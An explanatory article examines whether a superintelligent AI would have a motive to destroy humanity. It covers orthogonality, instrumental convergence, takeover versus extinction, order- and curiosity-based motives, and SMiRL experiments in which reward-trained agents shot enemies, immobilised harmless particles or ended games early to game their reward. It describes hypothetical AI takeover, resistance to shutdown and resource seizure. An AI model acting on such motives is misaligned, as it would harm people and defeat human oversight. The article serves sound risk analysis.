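# Would an AI have a motive to destroy humanity?

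## What counts as a motive to destroy humanity

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a system far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They disagree partly about what such a system could do and how well people could stop it, and partly about motive, meaning whether the system would have any reason to kill or remove humans and how strong that reason would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

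Newcomers tend to ask why a machine would want people dead. One guess is that a perfectly rational machine would prefer an orderly, predictable world and would find humans messy, wasteful or harmful. Other guesses are that it would want the land and energy people use, or would want to stop people from switching it off.

In fiction, the motive has mostly been hatred. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 Czech play that gave English the word "robot", artificial workers issue a manifesto that calls man a parasite. It orders robots everywhere to kill all mankind but save the factories, railways and mines, because work must go on. Radius, a robot with an unusually good brain, despises people because they "only give orders", and he wants to be their master. The machines of *The Matrix* (1999) keep humans alive in pods as a source of energy, but their enforcer, Agent Smith,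 loathes people. In a speech recorded in the fan-made *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, he complains about humans' smell and likens humanity to a virus that uses up every natural resource in one place and moves on to the next.

An AI need not have human grievances such as pride, resentment and disgust. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: pulp magazine covers used to show monsters from space carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists gave the monsters their own attraction to women, though a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would be unlikely to share it. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like humans than an alien, which would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury or its offspring.

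### Goals, and the lack of them

Philosophers and AI researchers talk about goals so they can discuss motives without assuming human feelings. A *final goal*, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with another goal. For example, people enjoy delicious food for its own sake, but they make plastic because it is useful. Both examples come from *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

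Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if it steers towards that outcome across a range of circumstances, whether or not it has any inner experience. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a common misconception that a *misaligned AI*, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, could threaten people only if it were conscious.

An AI has an instrumental goal only as long as it serves another goal. The supplement's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even with no fear of death, the robot will try to avoid being crushed by a truck, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. If sacrificing itself were the surest way to get the coffee delivered, it would do that instead. Similarly, an AI with an instrumental reason to remove humans would lose that reason once removing them stopped helping.

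Two claims about goals recur in the debate, and Bostrom gave both their usual wording. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so he can grant that such a goal might be irrational in some deeper sense. He also says that the thesis is about what is possible, and that a given combination might be hard to build. People usually use the thesis against optimists who expect a clever enough machine to be kind. It also counts against the newcomer's guess, since it implies that intelligence need not bring a love of tidiness either.

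*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the same supplement, gives the example of drivers who are heading for different towns but all stop for fuel. Bostrom lists five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids calling them "drives" because the word suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble. He claims only that many agents are *likely* to pursue these goals in a wide range of situations, and he allows that the presence of other powerful agents could change the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well.

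The remaining term is *indifference*, which means giving no weight to whether humans survive. An indifferent AI that makes paperclips would not go out of its way to hurt anyone or give up one paperclip to save anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on indifference, not malice.

### Wanting deaths, using them, and causing them

"Motive to destroy humanity" can cover three situations that call for different arguments.

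An AI might want humans dead because its final goal, or part of it, would be better satisfied by a world without people than by the same world with them. It would prefer them gone even if they were harmless and took up no room.

An AI might instead find human deaths useful for some other goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It may cooperate with people for years because cooperation gets it more computers, but it would stop as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity. It isn't hostile to people in themselves, so a change in its situation could remove its reason to kill them. Yudkowsky describes the same kind of motive in his much-repeated remark that humans are made of atoms an AI could use for something else.

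An AI might also kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a small model of this, in which the AI maximises some good, such as paperclips, instead of the consumption that keeps people alive. It diverts all energy and materials to making that good, so people go without and die. Humanity's probability of survival is then zero from the start, and so is its expected lifespan, but this follows directly from the assumption that the AI takes everything. The model does show that an AI with different goals and enough power could cause a fatal outcome without being hostile or conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic behaviour does not logically imply malevolent intention. They regard "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question to start from.

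Writers on the subject often conflate these situations. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an AI which concludes that people are in the way of its goals and need eliminating, and then compares the resulting extinction to the daily slaughter of insects on freeways. The human deaths are useful to the AI, while the insect deaths are a side effect of driving. The difference matters because people who are an obstacle might stop being one, by agreement or by surrender. If their deaths are only a side effect, nothing they offer will influence the AI unless it already has some reason to avoid killing them.

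The standard argument for extinction is similarly loose. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers in the AI risk debate, finds it in 14 chains of argument from 12 speakers. In this argument, AI systems become vastly more capable than people, pursue goals out of line with human welfare, and develop instrumental goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Most possible goals have no place for humans, so the AI "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity", causing extinction or catastrophic harm. But a goal with no place for humans is only indifferent to them, and it takes a further argument to show that the AI would have a reason to kill them or that pursuing the goal would have a side effect large enough to kill them.

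### Takeover and extinction

The last step of that chain also combines two outcomes, takeover and extinction. In a *takeover*, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. That could lead to *extinction*, the death of every human, but it could also leave people alive and powerless. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) counts a takeover as a catastrophe if humanity loses control of its future, if all humans lose the standing they need to lead flourishing lives, or if humanity dies out. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and allow that people could permanently lose their influence over the future while remaining materially prosperous.

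Extinction therefore needs its own argument. Human populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Evidence for an early step towards extinction is not enough to show that the later steps would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the steps that typically have to occur: a hazard involving AI has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival and recovery fail as well.

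Motive matters most once few people are left. An AI that wanted or needed everyone dead would have a reason to pursue survivors in remote places. An AI that only wanted control might kill many people while taking it and then have no reason to continue. This is one reason people who expect a takeover can still disagree about how many would die. If the deaths were a side effect of something else the AI was doing, it wouldn't pursue survivors, and the last of them would die only if the whole planet became uninhabitable.

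### When removal would pay

The possible motives are easier to weigh against one another with a simple comparison. It is a bookkeeping device and not an established model, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Compare a world from which the AI has removed humans with one in which they live on much as they do now. Removal pays only if

R + S + D > C + V

where

- R is the gain in resources, such as land, energy and matter;
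- S is the gain in safety, for instance from shutdown or from a rival AI that people might build;
- D is the AI's dislike of human presence, or how much worse it rates a world simply because people are in it;
- C is the cost of removing people, including the risk that the attempt fails or does damage;
- V is what living humans are worth to the AI, whether because they are useful or because it gives their survival some weight.

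The AI's final goals determine the units of measurement. For the machine that calculates pi, everything is measured in the expected number of digits of pi. For an indifferent AI, D is zero and V includes only what people can do for it.

Passing this test is not enough, because an AI with the power to remove humanity would have other options. It could *ignore* people and pursue its projects. It could *confine* them, as the machines in *The Matrix* do. It could *regulate* them, leaving them mostly free but forbidding, for example, the construction of new AI systems. It could also *move away* to places where nobody lives. Bostrom expects resources beyond Earth to become much easier to acquire as technology matures, since one successful self-reproducing probe could start settling a large part of the observable universe.

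These invented numbers show how an alternative can be worth more than removal. Let R be 6, S be 3, D be 0, C be 4 and V be 2. Removal is then worth 6 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 3, so it beats leaving people as they are. Suppose that confinement provides half of the resources and all of the safety, lowers C to 1, and destroys half of the value of living humans. Confinement is then worth 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the AI confines people instead of killing them.

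The physicist Max Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that people exist through an accident of history, and that no precisely stated problem in physics has humans as its best solution. A superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal, such as maximising the computing capacity of the universe, could therefore do better by eliminating them. If he is right that some better arrangement of the same matter always exists, the AI would have something to gain from replacing people. He does not say how large that gain would be, and his argument leaves out both the effort of removing people and the option of using other matter first.

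Side effects fit the comparison less neatly, because an AI that never considers removing people can still kill everyone if its project grows large enough. In that case people survive only if the AI changes its plans for their sake, and it will do so only if V is larger than what it would lose by the change.

The table shows where each candidate motive enters. Indifference appears in it although it is strictly the absence of a motive.

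| Candidate motive | Kind of goal | Place in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing order for its own sake | Final | Raises D |
| An objective that penalises change in the AI's surroundings | Final | Raises D |
| A judgement that humanity does harm | Final | Raises D |
| Hostility that a system picks up in training | Final | Raises D |
| A more predictable world to plan in | Instrumental | Raises S, and R if planning gets cheaper |
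| The land, energy and matter that people use | Instrumental | Raises R |
| The threat of shutdown or of a rival AI | Instrumental | Raises S |
| Human inefficiency | Instrumental | Raises R and lowers V |
| Indifference | None | Sets D to zero and leaves only usefulness in V |

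## An AI that values order for its own sake

The guess that a rational machine would clear people away because they are messy depends on four premises:

1. The AI has a final goal of keeping its surroundings orderly.
2. People make those surroundings less orderly.
3. The AI is able to remove people.
4. Removing them is its best way to get order.

If all four premises are true, the AI has a motive to kill. We can grant the premise that it could remove everyone, since that concerns ability rather than motive, but the other three need checking.

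The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that wants order above all, but gives no reason to expect one. People may expect one anyway because intelligence does involve a kind of order. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that any intelligent system with goals for the future benefits from finding simple explanations of what it has observed, because the regularities those explanations capture also help it plan. But the system seeks this order in its account of the world, as a means to its goals. It need not want the world itself to be more orderly, just as a meteorologist can want a simple theory of storms without wanting fewer storms.

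An AI could still end up with order as a final goal through its training. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) why nobody can choose an AI's goals exactly. Developers reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, and many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. A robot that earns rewards for tidy rooms might come to value tidy rooms, or rooms that look tidy on camera, or rooms with nobody in them. So an AI could acquire a dangerous taste for order that no one intended, but it is hard to say how likely that is. (Researchers have deliberately trained some agents to keep their surroundings stable, which is the nearest thing to a test.)

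### Four measures of order

Whether people make a place less orderly depends on what the AI counts as order.

*Entropy*, in the sense that information theory gives the word, is the average uncertainty about the state of something, measured in bits. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of 1 bit, which drops to zero when someone looks at it. Entropy depends on what the observer knows, so an AI can reduce it by changing the world or by watching the world more closely.

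*Description length* applies to one particular arrangement and needs no probabilities. For its theory, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the arrangement, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The first million digits of pi look patternless but have a very short description, because a small program can print them. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so an AI that used this measure could not always tell how orderly its surroundings were.

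*Symmetry* is a narrower idea. A symmetrical face is simple in that you can describe the whole face with its left half and an instruction to mirror it.

Schmidhuber's own proposal, *compression progress*, is the rate at which an observer finds shorter descriptions of what it has seen. It rewards discovering order, so an AI that pursued it would need a supply of things it didn't yet understand.

| Measure | World that scores best | Effect of people on the score |
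|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | One that the AI can predict with certainty | Harmful while they move unpredictably, harmless if they keep to a plan the AI knows |
| Short description | An empty space or an endlessly repeated pattern | Harmful, as is anything else with a complicated structure |
| Symmetry | Matter in the most symmetrical shapes possible | Slightly helpful, since bodies and many manufactured things are symmetrical |
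| Compression progress | A steady supply of data with simple rules still to be found | Helpful for as long as the AI is learning from them |

People clearly reduce order only if order is measured by how briefly the world can be described. Even by that measure, killing them would achieve little by itself, because a dead body takes about as long to describe as a living one. The AI would have to turn the bodies into something uniform, and it would have the same reason to do this to forests and coral reefs.

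### 10,000 people in eight places

Suppose an AI looks after an estate with 10,000 residents, and at any moment each resident is equally likely to be in any of eight places. The entropy of one resident's location is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the residents move independently, the total is 30,000 bits. An AI that values low entropy would want to reduce this total to zero.

Killing everyone would end the AI's uncertainty about where people are at any hour, but so would a fixed timetable that the AI knows and people follow. A wall that keeps people out of the eight places would also work if those are the only places the AI cares about. Cameras would show where everyone is now without moving anybody, but not where people will go next.

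People would not follow a timetable perfectly. Suppose each person is in the right place 99% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to be in any of the other seven. The uncertainty about where each person is would then be about 0.11 bits, or about 1,090 bits for everyone together. The timetable would still remove 96% of the original uncertainty, so killing people instead would remove only about 1,090 bits more.

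An attempt to kill everyone could also fail. Suppose a failed attack sends all 10,000 people into hiding, each equally likely to be in any of 64 places. The uncertainty about where they are is then 6 bits per person, or 60,000 bits in all, twice what the AI started with. If the chance of failure is more than about 1.8%, the attack leaves more uncertainty on average than the timetable does.

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate when killing would be the best choice. The AI would have to be almost certain of success, and people would have to be hard to regulate. Time matters too, because the killing would happen once, while somebody would have to enforce a timetable forever. If killing takes 1,000 units of effort and enforcement takes 10 a year, enforcement will have taken more effort in total after a century. An AI that discounts future effort at 5% a year would still prefer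 enforcement, because it would value the effort of enforcing the timetable forever at only 200 units today. A patient AI could also prevent births and wait, which would empty the eight places within a lifetime without a massacre, but if it did this everywhere, humanity would still go extinct.

Measuring description length instead of entropy gives a similar result. A record of where everyone was on each day of a year takes nearly 11 million bits if people move at random. If everyone has one fixed place, the record needs only a list of who belongs where. That list takes at most 30,000 bits, and far fewer if the AI assigns places by a simple rule such as alphabetical order. Killing everyone would eliminate the list too, but that would save less than 0.3% of the bits in the original record.

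The scope of the goal matters more than any of these drawbacks. If the AI wants order only in one warehouse, people elsewhere don't add to the disorder it cares about, and it can get what it wants by locking the door. It would have a reason to harm outsiders only if they might break in or switch it off, and its motive would then be safety. If the goal covers the whole world, the AI can't wall people off, though it could still put them on a timetable. But people would then be a small part of the problem. Wind, waves and insects are unpredictable too, and an AI determined to remove all uncertainty from the Earth would have to still the atmosphere, which would kill everyone even if the AI had no particular objection to people.

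The order argument is strongest for an AI that wants the whole planet uniform in every detail and sets no limit on its effort. For an AI with a more modest goal, removing humanity is rarely the best way to get order, so the fourth premise fails.

### Schmidhuber's curious machine

Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion, that a machine valuing simplicity would keep humans safe. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view to Schmidhuber, who helped develop a kind of recurrent neural network that large technology companies were using for speech recognition and translation by 2017. According to their summary of his papers and interviews, he thinks an AI would by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it.

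Schmidhuber's theory starts from a definition of beauty. Among comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen is beautiful in this sense, and so is a short proof. But a beautiful thing stops being interesting once the observer has fully understood it, so he defines interestingness as the first derivative of beauty, meaning the rate at which the description is getting shorter. His curious machine stores everything it observes, keeps looking for shorter descriptions, and receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits it saves. Newton's law of gravity would earn it a large reward, because a single formula would let it shorten its record of every falling apple.

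A machine that stays in a dark room learns nothing, because everything there is already predictable. It learns nothing from a screen of white noise either, because noise has no regularities to find. An AI with this goal would have no use for an empty Earth. It would want something to study, and humans produce science and art, which are full of regularities it might not have found yet.

Schmidhuber expected the AIs' fascination with humans to fade. In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation. Later they would be more interested in one another, and would leave for space, where there is far more sunlight. He told the consulting firm BCG, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that people don't kill ants merely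 because they are smarter than ants. At this stage humans would be safe because the AIs neglected them, rather than because the AIs found them interesting. This is a weaker argument, since Schmidhuber himself told The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species.

His recent work with Herrmann gives a more exact reason for interest to fade. They prove that when a program searches for shorter descriptions of some data, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows. The proof is about strings of bits, and they use it to study how a self-improving system should choose what to learn from. If the result also holds for learning from people, an AI that had learned nothing new from them for a long while should expect to learn little more, and should look elsewhere. Herrmann and Schmidhuber caution that what helps a human learn may not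 help an artificial system.

Schmidhuber does not think that every AI would have the goal he proposed. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once someone publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their machines many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. He thinks that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed".

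### The machine that reveals its seed

Schmidhuber presented his theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, doubted that simplification explains much creativity and asked where the compression was in a Jackson Pollock painting. Yudkowsky raised a more damaging objection in the question session. As he and Soares retell it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of their book's online supplement, an AI that only wanted to find simple explanations could build devices that produce complicated observations from a simple "seed" and then reveal the seed.

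The trick uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long stream of bits that look random. Suppose a device prints a million bits from a 256-bit seed. Until the AI knows the seed, it can't find a pattern and has to store all million bits. When the device reveals the seed, the AI can replace the stream with those 256 bits and a copy of the generator. The AI is rewarded for saving nearly a million bits, and it can start again at once with a new seed. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could satisfy its goal thousands or millions of times more per second this way than by keeping humans around to talk to.

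*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, a paper by Looks, attributes a similar thought experiment to Steve Rayhawk and works out when it succeeds. If the AI ignores computing time when it measures simplicity, it gains nothing from the trick. The stream already has a short description without the seed: a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the start of the stream. If computing time counts as it does in Schmidhuber's "speed prior", revealing a seed of n bits saves only about log n bits, which is 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. But no real computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and Schmidhuber meant his principle for machines with limited computing power, so the objection still applies to those machines.

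Looks suggests weighting the data so that the AI is rewarded for compressing the contents of books or images of human faces, but not for compressing random streams. This would stop the trick, but only because the designer had built in an interest in human things, so the AI's love of simplicity would no longer be what protected people.

The 2026 version of the theory does not obviously avoid the problem either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call a new object most interesting when it allows shorter descriptions of data the system already holds. A seed that arrives after the stream it generates meets this criterion, because the system can then replace the stored stream with a shorter description.

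Yudkowsky and Soares think Schmidhuber made a common mistake. He noticed that humans were one source of what the AI wanted and, they guess, never asked how it could get more. They argue that processes without human tastes find solutions people would not consider, and cite an experiment from the late 1970s in which Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae, rather than eating with restraint as one might have hoped. This is a good warning against assuming that an optimiser will choose the solution a person would like. It is only an analogy, though, since selective breeding does not weigh options as a planning AI would.

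### An AI that loves symmetry

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point using symmetry, which, unlike "truth" and "beauty", doesn't sound like a value that would look after people. An AI that cared about symmetry could have a reason to destroy humans, even though they are symmetrical and make millions of symmetrical car wheels. The atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and the materials of a whole civilisation could become factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

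Even if the AI had an odd idea of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, the people alive today would not be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could clone the best specimen repeatedly, or engineer better ones, and keep them wherever storing them took the fewest resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chicken farming. People who wanted eggs and meat bred chickens that lay faster and chickens with breasts so heavy that they can't walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the desire for eggs.

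The example shows that an AI's love of symmetry would give people little protection, even though the AI would consider them mildly good. In the terms of the comparison, D is zero or slightly below, and the motive comes from R, because the AI could make better use of the atoms. But it could get the same atoms from rock and seawater, which nobody would fight to keep. The example leads to extinction only if the AI wants so much matter that it eventually uses people too, or if removing them involves almost no effort or risk.

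### Musk's case for curiosity

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 with a hope much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Schmidhuber. That April, he said an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, just as humans would not wipe out chimpanzees, because humanity is an interesting part of the universe (The Decoder, 2023). In July, he said a "maximally curious" AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

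Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Its curiosity might also run out, just as scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments. Leaving society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone, "vaporize" the originals, and run simulations until it lost interest in those too.

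He adds that "curiosity" could mean several things inside a trained AI, and that some of them bring back the measures of order. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might prefer to destroy the solar system, because it could be completely certain about an empty one. This is the original order argument, with entropy as the measure. An AI that was curious about existing things but not about things that don't exist yet might forbid people to have children, because children would complicate what it was trying to understand. An AI drawn to complexity in the information-theoretic sense would want as much uncertainty as possible, unlike the first AI, and might replace humans with random noise, which is more complex by that measure.

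Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that xAI could give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they recall that when xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that an instruction can have very bad unintended effects, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would want after training designed to make it curious.

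Musk gave a fuller version of his argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny number of additional robots or solar cells, much like those it already had, and would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop. In other words, R is very small and V is larger. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks without being as interesting as whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as number, so a few more identical robots would not make up for the loss. That is a fair reply if the AI would replace humans with identical robots, but Patel was asking about something new. Musk also said that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties, and that he didn't expect humans to stay in control of something vastly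 more intelligent than they are.

### Failing to protect people and wanting to kill them

Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander were answering people who hoped that a taste for simplicity or curiosity would be enough to keep humans safe, and they are right that it would not be. Something other than free and healthy people would satisfy almost any such taste better, and a capable AI would probably find it. But this shows only that V is small. A motive to kill also requires a gain from killing, and a machine that reveals its own seeds works just as well in a desert, or on the Moon, while people live elsewhere.

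Alexander's prediction has the same gap. He expects the curious AI to vaporise people because they are "unnecessary and inconvenient". If people are only unnecessary, the AI has no reason to keep them, but it also has no reason to spend effort killing them. The motive must therefore come from the inconvenience, and he does not say what the inconvenience is or how large it is. The exception is his AI that prefers an empty solar system because it can be certain about it. That AI would have a motive, since it would rate the world higher with nobody in it.

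If V is small, meaning people are worth almost nothing to an AI, a slight gain in land or safety could be reason enough to remove them, unless the AI also cares a little about people themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think only that kind of care would keep people alive and well.

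## Agents trained to keep their surroundings stable

Researchers have built small agents that are rewarded for keeping their surroundings orderly, though nobody has built a superintelligence with that goal. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more total reward. Some of them share their environment with other agents that move unpredictably.

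### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, started from the idea that living things survive by keeping an orderly niche in a disorderly world. People build houses, for example, and so spare themselves most of the weather. Berseth and colleagues wanted to know whether the same aim could teach a machine useful behaviour without anyone giving it a task. They called their method surprise minimising reinforcement learning, or SMiRL. The reward at time t is

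r = log p(sₜ)

where sₜ is the state the agent finds itself in, and p is the probability that a model gave to that state beforehand. The model knows only the states the agent has already met in the current episode, meaning one run of the game. A familiar state therefore earns more than a strange one. Maximising this reward amounts to minimising an estimate of the entropy of the states the agent visits, so SMiRL makes low entropy a final goal.

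Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent looks at the current state, at its model of past states and at the number of steps so far, and chooses an action.
2. The world changes, partly because of the action and partly by itself.
3. The agent receives the log-probability of the new state.
4. It adds the new state to its record and refits the model.
5. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's choices towards those that earned more.

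In the block-stacking game Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been full in 10% of past states, finding it empty earns log 0.9, or about −0.11, and finding it full earns log 0.1, or about −2.30. The reward is the sum over all the squares. Since the game keeps dropping new blocks, the agent can keep the board familiar only by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training it played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In other tasks, a simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the simulator threw boxes at it.

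The agent can observe its own model, so it can accept surprise now to reduce it later. But it had no particular preference for staying alive. In early training runs, it ended Doom, a shooting game, as fast as it could because dying returned it to a familiar starting position. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable to prevent this. In Tetris, the agent piled blocks into a single tower to finish early, so they had to let the episode continue after a loss.

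### When others are the surprise

The tasks most relevant to motive are those in which other moving agents cause the surprise. In Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. The trained agent learned to dodge them, and Berseth and colleagues report that it also learned to shoot the enemies. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors to a room they cannot enter. An agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on to reach a quiet room later.

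The behaviour was similarly mixed in some old Atari games. In *Assault* the agent hid at the left of the screen but was good at shooting ships. In *Carnival* it reduced the number of moving objects, and the estimated entropy of the states it met was about 108, compared with 131 for an agent acting at random. In *River Raid* it did slightly worse than random.

An agent rewarded only for predictability sometimes destroyed the things that moved, but this is weak evidence that it would destroy harmless neighbours. The enemies in Doom attack the player, and shooting is one of the few actions these games allow. The appendix that mentions *Carnival* describes the behaviour in only half a sentence.

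A recent test found a much smaller effect. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) put eight real mice in an arena with a robot predator that chased them and puffed air at them when it caught them. They also trained a simulated mouse, which earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a puff. It succeeded about 80% of the time, close to the real animals' 86%, but it ran straight past the predator, while the real mice crept along walls and waited. Han and colleagues then added a SMiRL-style reward, hoping to make the simulated mouse more cautious. Its paths spread out a little in the middle of the arena but otherwise stayed much the same.

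The simulated mouse could only move around, so the test says nothing about whether it would have stopped the robot. The reward also differed from the original: it depended on errors in predicting the next state, and a pursuer whose next move is easy to predict causes few of those. (The formula as printed pays the agent for surprise instead of charging for it. The accompanying text describes a penalty, so this is probably a misprint.)

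### The dark room

An agent trained to avoid surprise can go somewhere dull and stay there, which is easier than fighting its neighbours. Neuroscientists already knew this point as an objection to the *free-energy principle*, a theory associated with Karl Friston. It holds that all living things act to keep surprise low, where surprise means the improbability of what they sense. Critics said that if this were true, animals would find a dark, unchanging room and never leave it.

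*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that an event is surprising only relative to what an agent expects. On his account, animals minimise H(s | m), the entropy of their sensations given m, their model of the world, which evolution and learning have built up. The objection assumes that they minimise H(s), the entropy of their sensations alone. A creature that expects light, food and company will find a dark room very surprising and will leave, though animals that live in caves have models suited to caves.

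Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if an agent may have any expectations at all, then whatever it does can be described as avoiding surprise, and the theory becomes true by definition. If the agent has no expectations beyond raw sensory data, the theory has content but predicts that the agent will stay in a dark room. Clark, the philosopher, also worries that the theory accommodates too much, and thinks how much of the human mind it explains is an open question. Lundh's (2026) review of a book on the theory, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making the dark-room objection again. Lundh gives Friston's reply and adds that people who enter a dark room turn on the light, because minimising expected surprise includes finding out what is there.

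Even if the reply is right about animals, it may not be reassuring about machines. An AI that had learned its expectations in a world full of people would find a world without people surprising. But in Friston's account an agent can also reduce surprise by changing its model, so an AI that keeps learning could get used to their absence.

Suppose an AI has watched a town square for 1,000 days and seen people in eight equally common arrangements, so each day brings about 3 bits of surprise. It estimates the probability of a scene by counting past occurrences, adding one to each count so that an empty square has a probability above zero. The first empty day would bring about 10 bits of surprise. By the 145th empty day in a row, the empty square would be less surprising than the crowds were, and after a little over 400 days the AI would have accumulated less total surprise than if everyone had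 stayed. These numbers are invented, but any agent that learns this way would eventually reach such a point. The AI's expectations would protect people only if those expectations were fixed or the AI cared mostly about the near future.

The dark room is also a practical problem for SMiRL, because an agent that sees only part of its world can ignore whatever is out of view. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, built a world with two rooms. One was empty, and in the other two particles moved around until the agent "tagged" them, which stopped them for good. They compared three goals:

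| What the agent tries to keep low | What it did |
|---|---|
| Surprise in what it currently sees | Often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving |
| Uncertainty about where things are now | Found the particles and watched them |
| Variety over time in the whole situation, including what is out of sight | Found the particles and stopped them |

They illustrate the goal in the last row with a robot that loses sight of a goat. The robot looks for the goat, then builds a fence around it to keep track of where it is.

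Unlike the enemies in Doom, the particles were harmless, so this experiment is better evidence that a goal of stability can lead an agent to interfere with things that pose no threat to it. The agent left the particles alone or immobilised them depending on whether things out of sight counted towards its score. But tagging carried no penalty, always worked, and was the only way the designers had provided to control a particle. An agent might interfere less if controlling things took effort and sometimes failed.

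### Office workers on a schedule

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied SMiRL to electricity prices. The controller receives the grid's prices each day and sets its own hourly prices for office workers, who shift their consumption to save money. It earns reward for a low electricity bill, plus a weighted SMiRL reward. Surprise is measured from how much electricity people use each hour, so the SMiRL reward is higher when they do the same thing every day. Arnold and colleagues describe this as adjusting people's habits within a stable system.

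The study was a simulation with no real workers, meant to prepare for an experiment in an actual office. The SMiRL reward made electricity use steadier from day to day, and the controller reached its best performance after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, but the final energy reward was no higher. The SMiRL reward worked best at a weight of about 0.12. A weight of 0.01 made hardly any difference, and at 0.25 or more the controller did worse than one with no SMiRL reward.

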